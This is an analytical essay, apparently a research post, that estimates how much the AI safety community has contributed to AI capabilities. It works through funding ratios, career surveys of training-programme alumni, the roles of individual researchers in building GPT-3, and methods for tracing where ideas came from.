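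The connections were personal as well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Funding totals leave out these ties. They also don't distinguish money given for a say in safety decisions from money given for processors, even if the first was meant to make the lab more careful and the second to make it faster.

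Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may not have been the price of its board seat. A defender of the grant who had reread the 2016 correspondence recalled Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than a sale, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. Young companies commonly give board seats to major backers. The same person conceded that it is hard to show what any single director changed, but described Karnofsky's role as keeping safety and governance on the agenda and getting the other leaders to spend time on them.

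Opinions of the grant to OpenAI vary widely. In the discussion of Remmelt's post, Ryan Greenblatt calls it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy has ever made, because the influence cost so little. Another commenter quotes Karnofsky from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which he considered bad, other things being equal. He thought OpenAI's overall effect was highly debatable, and said the grant should be judged separately because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions.

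### Whether OpenAI would have raised money sooner

A small sum can matter a great deal if it keeps an organisation going until someone else is ready to fund it. People have argued over whether the grant did this for OpenAI.

The defender who had reviewed the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant. In the defender's view, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, or the other early donors would have given more.

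A sceptic replied that OpenAI needed an impressive result before Microsoft would pay $1 billion, and might have run out of money before getting one. Cutting-edge research is unpredictable, and when an expensive experiment fails, whether the team adjusts it and tries again may depend on how much money it has left. The sceptic compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a winner.

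If each million dollars has a 1 per cent chance of finding a winner, the chance of at least one winner from *n* million dollars is 1 − 0.99^*n*. OpenAI's donations without the grant came to about $103 million, which gives a 64.5 per cent chance. With the grant they came to $133 million, which gives 73.7 per cent, about nine percentage points more. But if OpenAI could have drawn on the whole promised billion, it was almost certain to find a winner anyway, and the last $30 million adds less than two thousandths of a percentage point. The sceptic accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. The 1 per cent figure is invented, so the example shows only how strongly the answer depends on what other money was available.

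The defender thought the urn was a poor comparison. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to find another $30 million, at any valuation, and investors demand a much less impressive model for $30 million than for $1 billion. The defender had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI research company, and had watched it raise several rounds with a good story and modest technical milestones. OpenAI's founders also had excellent credentials, and their original backers had promised up to $1 billion. The sceptic answered that a start-up building products on existing methods can raise money predictably, but one trying to advance the methods is riskier. The sceptic added that OpenAI would have had to compete for investors with many other AI companies.

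The evidence from the trial weakens one of the defender's arguments, because the promised billion was not readily available. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash". In 2018, OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got half. Professional investors were also nervous. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that his stake in OpenAI was twice as large as any initial investment his firm had made before, and that it was the only one for which he had sent his own investors a letter of apology, admitting how foolhardy it looked.

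Still, Khosla did invest. And when Musk held back his money during an argument over control of OpenAI, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. This is a documented case of one donor replacing another within months, during the period the grant covered. At the 2018 pace of fundraising, $30 million was about seven months of donations, which a few wealthy people could have supplied.

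So the grant probably did not save OpenAI, though it may well have let it stay a charity for some months longer. It is harder to say whether an earlier turn to investors would have made AI progress faster or slower. OpenAI would have had commercial money sooner, but less to show investors. Karen Hao recounts in *Empire of AI* that Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft holding out against the investment, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 swayed him just enough. Had OpenAI gone to Microsoft a year earlier, it would not have had that model to demonstrate and might have settled for much less money, from Microsoft or someone else.

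The grant also looks small beside the billions of dollars a year that OpenAI's leaders concluded AGI would take. They reached that estimate in early 2017, around the time Open Philanthropy approved the grant, and its $10 million a year was at most 1 per cent of that.

### Safety giving against industry spending

The other ratio compares philanthropic spending on AI safety with industry spending on AI. Effective altruists call a problem neglected when it gets few resources for its size, and they look for such problems because an extra dollar tends to achieve more there.

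One company's bills give a sense of scale. Anthropic had contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion falling due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. They are part of roughly $900 billion in longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Donors would have to spend $707 million on safety in those twelve months to match 1 per cent of the $70.7 billion. Spending $100 million would match 0.14 per cent, and spending $10 million, the yearly rate at which Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, would match 0.014 per cent. In 2017 the OpenAI grant was so much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in the field that Open Philanthropy published an explanation of its size.

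Fundraising gives a rough idea of how quickly the industry's funding has grown. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in its Lightspeed round of March 2025. It announced a $65 billion round in May 2026 and took in another $117.6 billion that November. These figures cover only one company and show money raised rather than spent.

Calculating safety funding as a percentage of AI spending for the whole of 2025 or 2026 would require matching annual totals from every large AI developer and every safety donor. These totals are hard to assemble because technology companies build data centres that serve both AI and other products, and private donors don't have to publish their gifts. A quoted percentage is therefore hard to judge without a list of what it counts as AI spending and as safety funding.

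The ratio of donors' spending on safety research to the industry's spending on AI does not measure the community's contribution to AI progress. Suppose that in some year donors spend $100 million and the industry spends $100 billion. The ratio is 0.1 per cent whether safety-minded investors supplied none of the industry's money or $5 billion of it, which would be 5 per cent of the total.

The OpenAI grant is hard to classify in both calculations. Open Philanthropy made it under its programme on risks from advanced AI, so a count of grants by programme would record the $30 million as safety giving. But Open Philanthropy wrote in the grant notice that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, so most of what the grant supported was capabilities work.

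Philanthropic totals also leave out safety research that the labs pay for themselves. The amounts promised for that research, like early investments, become a smaller share of the total as the labs grow. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Will Aldred, another commenter on Remmelt's post, pointed out that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would be 311 times as large after four years, and the promised amount would be 0.06 per cent of it.

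### Anthropic's gains as charity

Philanthropic funding may soon grow enormously, and the new money will come from the labs. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez values their combined holdings at about $142 billion, which makes the pledges worth about $114 billion. That would pay for 19 months of Anthropic's commitments at the current yearly rate.

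The pledges are voluntary and, according to the prospectus, not legally binding. Very little of the wealth is in cash so far. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the public offering, or roughly $2 billion in total. Some of the giving has started. According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dario Amodei has moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donor recommends where the money goes. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $380 million, nearly thirteen times the OpenAI grant.

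Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) puts the equity of Anthropic's employees at close to $250 billion at that price. Giving away a tenth of it would add about $25 billion.

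According to Brockman's testimony, the charity that received less than $150 million from OpenAI's early donors now holds a stake in the company worth more than $150 billion.

The founders pledged this money to philanthropic causes in general, not to AI safety in particular, and much of it could go to global health or animal welfare. But even a small part would change the ratio. If 1 per cent of the founders' pledged wealth went to AI safety each year, that would be about $1.1 billion, or 1.6 per cent of Anthropic's commitments for the year.

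Later donations don't change the community's input share for earlier years. A gift to a safety charity in 2027 can't be added to or subtracted from money invested in a lab in 2021. Tallinn's purchase of Anthropic shares remains an input to AI progress however he spends the proceeds. The gains also don't measure what the early backers put in, since most of the rise in value came from later work and from what later buyers were willing to pay.

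The new money will make it harder to sort funders. Under a funding rule, an organisation that relies on grants from Anthropic's founders belongs to the safety community, even though its budget comes from the success of a frontier lab. If it also evaluates Anthropic's models or argues for limits on what the company may build, its income depends on the share price of the business it is judging. Government institutes and foundations with no stake in AI could reduce that dependence if they gave enough. For now, the exposure is large. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on the second, which cut the value of the founders' pledges by about $11 billion.

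## Counting the people

One way to count people is to start with everyone who entered the field to reduce the risk of catastrophe and see what they did next. Another is to start with an important model and identify who built it. These methods can give opposite impressions of the safety community, because very few of its members may go into capabilities work, yet some of them may lead it.

### Following a cohort

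People are easiest to follow through training programmes, which keep lists of participants, most of whom applied because AI worried them. One such programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Critics say these programmes drive AI progress by encouraging talented people who end up doing capabilities work. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, responds to this criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) and calls the concern real and important.

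Researchers can measure the flow of people from a programme into jobs by listing everyone who finished by some date, waiting a fixed time, and sorting their jobs into safety, capabilities and everything else. Someone at MATS wrote on LessWrong that the programme's ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs is 8 to 1, citing its long-run career data, but didn't give the number of people, the date or the definition of either kind of job.

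The programme's published survey gives a different ratio. In early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are bad), 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, and one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities.

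MATS originally published a figure of 7 per cent for capabilities, based on five people. Two of them had not finished the programme in the period covered, and two more had replied in September 2024, too late for the rest of the analysis. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of people.

| Who counts | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected survey, with independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
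| Corrected survey, jobs and internships only | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| The same, plus the two late replies | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| The same, plus all four excluded people | 35 | 5 | 7 to 1 |

Four people are enough to lower the ratio from 35:1 to 7:1. MATS reasonably objects to adding only the two late replies, because the survey also leaves out several other alumni who replied late. But one case in 72 is very little evidence. Even if the 72 were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 7.5 per cent.

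The alumni who replied probably weren't a random sample. The response rate was 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni, 85 of whom did not reply. Someone who has left to build larger models may be less inclined to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, so a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that 10 per cent work on capabilities. (The announcement's own figure of 10 per cent is for alumni who co-founded safety start-ups.) For 10 per cent of the 2024 group to have worked on capabilities, about 15 of the 85 who didn't reply, or roughly one in six, would have to have done so, which isn't far-fetched. The two figures also cover different cohorts and probably different dates, so both could be right.

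The number of people counted as working on safety also depends on when the count is taken, because people need time to find jobs and can later leave them. Among scholars who stayed on for an extension phase in spring 2024, MATS found 61 per cent working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22 per cent doing some safety-related work. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD and join a safety team at Anthropic, partly to gain experience of "frontier scaling lab engineering". A count that spring would have listed this person as a doctoral student, though some years later they might be on any team in the company.

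### Jobs that are hard to classify

Some alumni on safety teams at frontier labs told MATS that they worked on both alignment and capabilities. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd says that "all safety work is capabilities work". On that view, the 35 people in the safety column also contribute to capabilities, and a head count can't measure how much.

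The problem is worst at Anthropic, where any estimate of how staff divide between safety and capabilities depends on who classifies the projects. In *What just happened?*, Ngo singles out two of these projects, scalable oversight and the automation of alignment research. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Ngo expects it to produce useful training data for current models without becoming good enough to oversee much stronger ones. Ngo also considers automating alignment research extremely similar to automating capabilities research. Everyone on Anthropic's scalable oversight team, led by Sam Marks, does safety work by job title, but Ngo might classify much of their output as capabilities work.

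Classifying people by employer is easier but reveals less. MATS reports that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, a British government institute and several non-profits, but doesn't break the number down. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Its analysis sorts employers into types such as safety organisations, frontier labs, government and universities, so it doesn't show whether an alumnus at a frontier lab works on safety. MATS also warns that respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

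Public profiles avoid the problem of missing replies. One researcher used them to compile the careers of 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, about a third of them from MATS. The researcher estimated that around 30 of the 647, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Those 30 may include people in policy or operations, who don't build models. The researcher made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools and partly by eye, and advised treating it as a rough guide.

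In the same data, adding up the programmes' own totals counts some people more than once. The nine lists have 665 entries for 647 people, and 139 of those people had done at least one other fellowship, sometimes outside the nine programmes.

Other programmes publish less about participants' later careers. ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment research, reported after its January 2026 session that 24 participants were applying for full-time technical safety jobs or planned to. Someone would have to contact them again to learn how many got such jobs.

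Some moves are public and can be counted without a survey. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, so if membership in the safety community depends on funding, three members left for capabilities work. This is less clear if membership depends on motive, because people can study trends in AI without doing it to prevent a catastrophe.

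The safety community's share of the capabilities workforce depends on the total number of capabilities researchers, not just on the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among the people it trains. If 10 per cent of MATS's 446 fellows do capabilities work, that is about 45 people. They would be less than half of one per cent of the 10,000 capabilities researchers in a scenario imagined by one participant in the LessWrong discussion. Even if half of the fellows had gone into capabilities, they would make up only about 2 per cent. By this measure, the training programmes have added very little to the capabilities workforce.

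MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, after OpenAI had built GPT-3 and Anthropic had been founded, so its records can't include the people whose influence is most in dispute.

### One founder among a hundred

Head counts mislead when a few people matter far more than the rest. Suppose 100 people enter the field for safety reasons, and 80 end up in safety work, 10 in capabilities work and 10 elsewhere. Safety leads capabilities 8 to 1 by head count. If one of the ten in capabilities founds a frontier lab and advances AI as much as 100 ordinary researchers would, the head count is still 8 to 1. But the ten together then advance AI as much as 109 ordinary researchers would, and the founder accounts for 92 per cent of that.

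The weight of 100 is a guess about the founder's effect. An input share counts the founder's working hours like anyone else's. Safety work may have outliers too. If one of the 80 also counts for 100, the safety side comes to 179, which is 1.6 times the capabilities side.

Surveys measure such people's contributions badly. In this example, the group's true contribution to capabilities is 109 units, including the founder's 100. Suppose 46 per cent of the 100 people reply, the response rate among MATS's alumni, and the founder is as likely to reply as anyone else. There is a 54 per cent chance that the survey misses the founder and puts the total at about 9 units. If the founder does reply, adjusting for the missing replies turns the founder's 100 units into 217, and the estimate comes to about 226.

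Even if everyone in a small group answers a survey, the group may include no one with a rare career. If one entrant in 100 becomes a founder, a random group of 72 entrants will contain no founder about 48 per cent of the time. A sensible approach is to use surveys for ordinary careers and look at exceptional people one at a time.

### Dario Amodei and the scaling of GPT

Ngo describes GPT-1, the small 2018 model that began the GPT series, as mainly the project of OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, not Amodei. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei's safety researchers had been using human feedback to train a simulated figure to do backflips, and he became interested in GPT because he wanted to try the technique on a language model. Radford collected a larger, more varied set of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models. The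 largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network).

OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous, and a larger model might be more so. Amodei argued that the company should nevertheless scale up as fast as possible, then delay releasing the result and use its lead to make the model safe. Altman agreed.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to train a single model on all of them. Until then, a model trained on a few dozen chips had counted as large, and PhD students at Stanford and MIT considered ten a luxury. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted the plan would work, and some preferred smaller steps, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted and got his way, with support from other leaders. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, Greg Brockman to raise the company's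 profile, and Altman to make the biggest possible bet. The result, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

In Hao's account, Amodei was the main reason GPT-3 was so large so soon. The account also suggests that OpenAI would have kept enlarging its language models without him, since Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all wanted to and the internal critics mostly objected to the pace.

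Amodei's motives were mixed as well. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. A rule that counts anyone who acted at least partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe would include him. But dividing his work by motive would require knowing how much each reason mattered to him, which he may not know himself.

Safety researchers at OpenAI did not all agree with Amodei. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby quotes Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher there, recalling that they struggled to get the models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Paul Christiano, contrary to Mallaby's account, opposed the strategy internally. A head count of safety-minded staff would include Christiano and Amodei in the same group.

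Hao and Ngo also disagree about whether anyone else would have started a race to build such enormous models. Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have, because of its rich backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks this ignores the falling price of computing power, which would eventually have let other companies afford large language models. Ngo's argument that such models would have arrived anyway is more convincing, while Hao's evidence bears more on when they would have arrived.

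### The authors of GPT-3

The author list of the paper that introduced GPT-3 offers a way to check how far Amodei was an exception. Eight of the 31 people listed (26 per cent) also appear on Anthropic's first research paper, from late 2021: Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan.

At least two others have documented links to safety work. Ngo names Jeffrey Wu among the alignment-motivated researchers who worked on WebGPT, a later OpenAI project, and Daniel Ziegler went on to Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Including them brings the count to 10 of 31, or 32 per cent. Adding Sutskever would make it 11, but he did not lead a safety team until 2023, three years after GPT-3.

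The share is larger among the people who did the central engineering. The paper credits seven authors with building the large models and the systems that trained them. Five of the seven (Brown, Mann, Amodei, Ziegler and Wu) are among the ten with links to safety.

People with ties to the safety community did a good deal of the work on GPT-3, far more than the size of a lab's alignment team would suggest. The count is weaker evidence of their motives. Joining Anthropic in 2021 suggests that a person cared about safety in 2020, but some may have joined to follow a manager they liked or to get shares in a new company. The count also leaves out anyone who worried about catastrophe but said little about it and stayed at OpenAI.

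Choosing GPT-3 also favours a high estimate of the community's share. GPT-1 had four authors, and none of them appears on Anthropic's first paper. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design that every GPT model uses. A fair measure would cover all the important papers of a period, chosen before anyone looked at who wrote them.

### Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, recalls that its most senior scientists had strong ideas about which algorithms would lead to AGI. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that it would need some kind of body, even if only a simulated one. They saw GPT-1 and GPT-2 as feats of engineering and gave them little attention.

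Irving brought a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a machine with no experience of the physical world. Irving replied that the people who wrote the text had that experience, and their writing captured much of what they had learned from it. According to Mallaby, he also knew that OpenAI had trained unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't share this with his new colleagues and could only say that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae, another researcher, started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

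The two books give different reasons for DeepMind's shift toward language models. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Hao mentions the same paper, describing it as a memo that Irving circulated soon after he arrived, but writes that the lab decided to put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Hao also writes that Irving arrived at roughly the same time as GPT-3's commercial launch in June 2020, although the dates in the book put the two events eight months apart.

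If GPT-3 would have persuaded DeepMind anyway, Irving can't have brought the decision forward by much more than those eight months. He may have saved more time afterwards, because he had already seen how another lab trained such models.

The community's total is about the same whichever book is right. If Irving changed DeepMind's course, a safety researcher was responsible, and if GPT-3 did, much of the credit goes to a team that Amodei led. Adding both men's influence in full would count the same change twice.

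### Labour compared with money

Ryan Greenblatt thinks people like these mattered far more than the community's grants. In the discussion under Remmelt's post, he guesses that people who worked at OpenAI for effective altruist or longtermist reasons (longtermists give great weight to the distant future) brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He says Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was not the reason most of them worked there. He doesn't show how he arrived at his estimate, which he says is higher than those of other people he talks to.

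Market prices give his comparison some support. In 2012, Google paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and his two students, or nearly $15 million each. At that price, the whole grant would have paid for two researchers.

Adding labour and money together risks double counting. If a lab pays a researcher out of a donation, counting both the donation and the full value of the researcher's work counts the salary twice. The researcher adds only the value of the work minus the pay. Suppose 20 people at a lab each accept $500,000 a year because they believe in the mission, when a rival would pay $2 million for the same work. Together they give the lab $30 million a year that appears in no list of grants. The numbers are invented, but a group that size could contribute as much in one year as Open Philanthropy did in three.

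### Who else would have filled the posts

Nick Laing, replying to Greenblatt, was surprised that having effective altruists at OpenAI instead of other people could make such a big difference, because OpenAI was an attractive employer and would have hired someone else if the effective altruists had stayed away.

How much their absence would have cost the lab depends on how long each post would have stayed empty and how good the substitute would have been. If a post lasts *T* months, stays empty for *v* of them, and then goes to someone who does a fraction *p* of the original person's work, the lab loses this fraction of the work:

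[*v* + (1 − *p*)(*T* − *v*)] / *T*.

If an ordinary engineer left and the lab took three months to hire a substitute who was 90 per cent as productive, it would lose 21 per cent of the engineer's output over two years. If a research leader left and the lab took a year to find a successor who was half as effective, it would lose 75 per cent. So replacement weakens the case for counting rank-and-file staff much more than the case for counting people like Amodei.

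A lab's loss from missing a hire also differs from the industry's. Suppose a safety-minded engineer takes a job at OpenAI, and the runner-up goes to Google and builds language models there. OpenAI would have done nearly as well with the runner-up, but the industry now has both. If the engineer would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the workforce has grown by almost one person. If the runner-up had left AI instead, it would hardly have grown. The objection that others would have filled the posts therefore weakens as able people become scarce relative to jobs.

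People willing and able to work on AGI were scarce in the years that matter most here. Ngo recalls that in 2018 both of the DeepMind teams that took AGI seriously had trouble recruiting. The safety team mainly hired people without a conventional machine learning background. The team trying to build AGI consisted mostly of engineers, because so few research scientists wanted to work on it. Anyone willing and able to do this work would have been hard to replace then. Far more people want such jobs now, and the pay is high. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who works on safety, expects that a capabilities job would pay ten times as much.

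Little of the career data shows who would have done the work otherwise. An outside evaluator who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it turned away. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. The headhunting records of 80,000 Hours are more relevant. They include 15 cases of an organisation hiring someone it was not otherwise considering, though the organisation might have found someone else just as good.

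The evaluator suggests comparing applicants whom a programme barely accepted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should be similar, so if more of the accepted group were doing capabilities work 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so it has plenty of applicants who narrowly missed out. But a study would need about 435 people on each side of the line, more than three whole cohorts, to reliably tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. It also wouldn't measure the programme's effect on exceptional applicants, who were never close to being rejected.

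Finding another able person might not have been enough to replace the few who led the work. By Hao's account, Google and Facebook already had researchers who wanted to build much larger language models after seeing GPT-3. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged the company to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's leaders weren't interested either, so its researchers used what computing power they could find. Anyone who replaced Amodei would also have needed executives willing to spend the money, and OpenAI, unlike Google and Facebook, already had them.

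## Tracing ideas from safety research into AI systems

When Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind, he brought an argument about language that he had worked out at OpenAI. Counts of staff or salaries don't include ideas like this. Crediting the safety community with an idea requires showing the path it took, called its idea lineage, from the work where it first appeared to a system that uses it. The evidence for a lineage ranges in strength from a resemblance that may be coincidence to a designer's statement of where a technique came from.

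### Three ways to follow an idea

Citation tracing starts with one paper. A researcher collects the later papers that cite it and checks whether each one uses the idea or only mentions it. The researcher then does the same for the papers that use it, until the citations lead to a working system or stop. The method takes few resources, and other people can check the results. But authors cite some papers out of courtesy, and they stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge. The leading labs also publish little about how they build their newest models, so many ideas can't be traced through the last step into a product.

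An innovation count starts with a set of finished models. Someone lists the techniques in each model, finds the earliest publication of each technique and records who wrote it. Adding up the entries gives each company or group a share. The result depends on how finely the list divides techniques, since the transformer could be one entry or a dozen. A simple count also gives a small improvement the same weight as a breakthrough.

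Historical reconstruction uses interviews, letters and internal documents to establish who told what to whom. It can uncover ideas that never appeared in a paper, such as Irving's warning that DeepMind was falling behind, but it is slow and depends on people's memories and on who agrees to talk. Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby both drew on interviews for their books.

### Two studies with opposite answers

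In the 1960s two US government agencies paid for studies that traced useful technology back to earlier research. The Defense Department wanted to know what its research money had produced. For *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. They compared each with the equipment it replaced and traced whatever was new back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work of testing it. The teams spent about three months on each piece of equipment, looked no further back than the Second World War, and documented 710 events.

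They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from basic research not aimed at a practical problem.

Hindsight also compared the Defense Department's share of research spending with its share of the ideas used in weapons. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. The department therefore provided a little over 60 per cent of the money, but it had paid directly for about 85 per cent of the new knowledge that weapons designers used. A group's share of the money can be a poor guide to its share of the ideas, particularly if it pays for research close to its own needs.

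The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, got a very different answer in *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES followed five innovations back as far as the 1850s: the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid for study). The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the key events were research with no practical mission, 20 per cent were research with a practical mission, and 10 per cent were development.

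Much of the disagreement comes from the time span. In TRACES, 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. By ten years before, the figures were 85 and 62 per cent. The table applies shorter windows to 100 typical events, assuming that all the development work took place in the last ten years.

| Events counted | Non-mission | Mission-oriented | Development | Non-mission share |
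|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 12 | 10 | 48% |
| Last 10 years | 11 | 8 | 10 | 37% |

Limiting TRACES to a window as short as Hindsight's lowers its share of non-mission research from 70 to 48 per cent, still far above Hindsight's 0.3 per cent. The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining gap. TRACES followed inventions from their beginnings. Hindsight studied upgrades and left out everything the old and new equipment had in common, including the physics both relied on. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in the journal *Science*, reported that only 10 per cent of the innovations they traced had existed when engineers designed the earlier equipment.

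Both studies also suited their sponsors. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that an early version of the Hindsight findings had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After federal science agencies expressed concern, the authors softened this to say that recent science had contributed most when it was directed.

Tracing ideas also requires choosing a time span, and here a short one raises the safety community's share, because few of its members worked on neural networks before about 2015. A history that begins in that year leaves out the standard method of training neural networks, which researchers worked out decades earlier, and the use of graphics chips to run it. A study of the changes between two recent versions of a chatbot would also leave out the transformer.

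### Epoch AI's count of innovations

While working at Epoch AI, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) made an early count of innovations used in language models in *Who is leading in AI?*. They took a list of techniques from a survey of the field, found the earliest publication of each and noted which companies its authors worked for. They then read the papers describing the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 and recorded which techniques each model used. A technique that eight of the ten models used counted eight times.

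Developers had adopted Google's innovations most often, even though Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately. OpenAI came second, with about a third as many adoptions, followed by Meta and DeepMind. Nvidia and two Chinese companies, Baidu and Zhuiyi, had smaller totals.

These results put a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. Google's techniques were adopted about three times as often as OpenAI's. DeepMind's were adopted no more often than OpenAI's, and Meta's at least as often as DeepMind's. Even if the community got credit for everything from OpenAI and DeepMind, its share would therefore be at most a third of all adoptions. The true share should be well below that, because most people at both labs had no known connection to the community. This limit assumes that nobody at Google or Meta belonged to the community.

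Counting by employer can also misplace credit. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, is one of Google's most widely adopted techniques. Two of its three inventors were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, divided his time between the university and Google. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI. The 2016 paper that introduced the technique still doesn't count as the safety community's if credit depends on people's motives at the time of the work.

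Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch's data to show where notable models come from, but it counts whole models, not the techniques inside them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much computing power individual techniques save. They attributed most of the savings they could explain to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which Google invented. If techniques are weighted by their effect, the transformer therefore counts for more than all the others together. A community that supplied many small improvements would score much lower on that measure than in Epoch's count.

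### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. Given enough text to learn from, a model with *N* parameters had a loss of roughly

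*L* = (*K* / *N*)^0.076,

where *K* is a constant. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by about 16 per cent. With a curve like this, a lab could estimate how good an enormous model would be before paying to train it.

The link from this paper to GPT-3 is unusually well documented. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3 four months later, says that the decision to train very large models on less text than usual relied on the scaling analysis. Several people worked on both papers.

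The path from there to today's models is less direct. Kaplan's group had advised labs to spend most of any extra computing power on making models larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. They trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and Chinchilla performed better. Developers who followed DeepMind's advice were using OpenAI's general idea with a corrected balance between model size and text.

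The idea is also older than the 2020 paper. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017, and Kaplan's group cited them. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that around 2018 Dario Amodei wrote a long document arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, the view that simple methods would achieve a great deal with enough computing power. Amodei never released it, so a citation search would find Baidu's paper but miss this document, which may have mattered more inside OpenAI.

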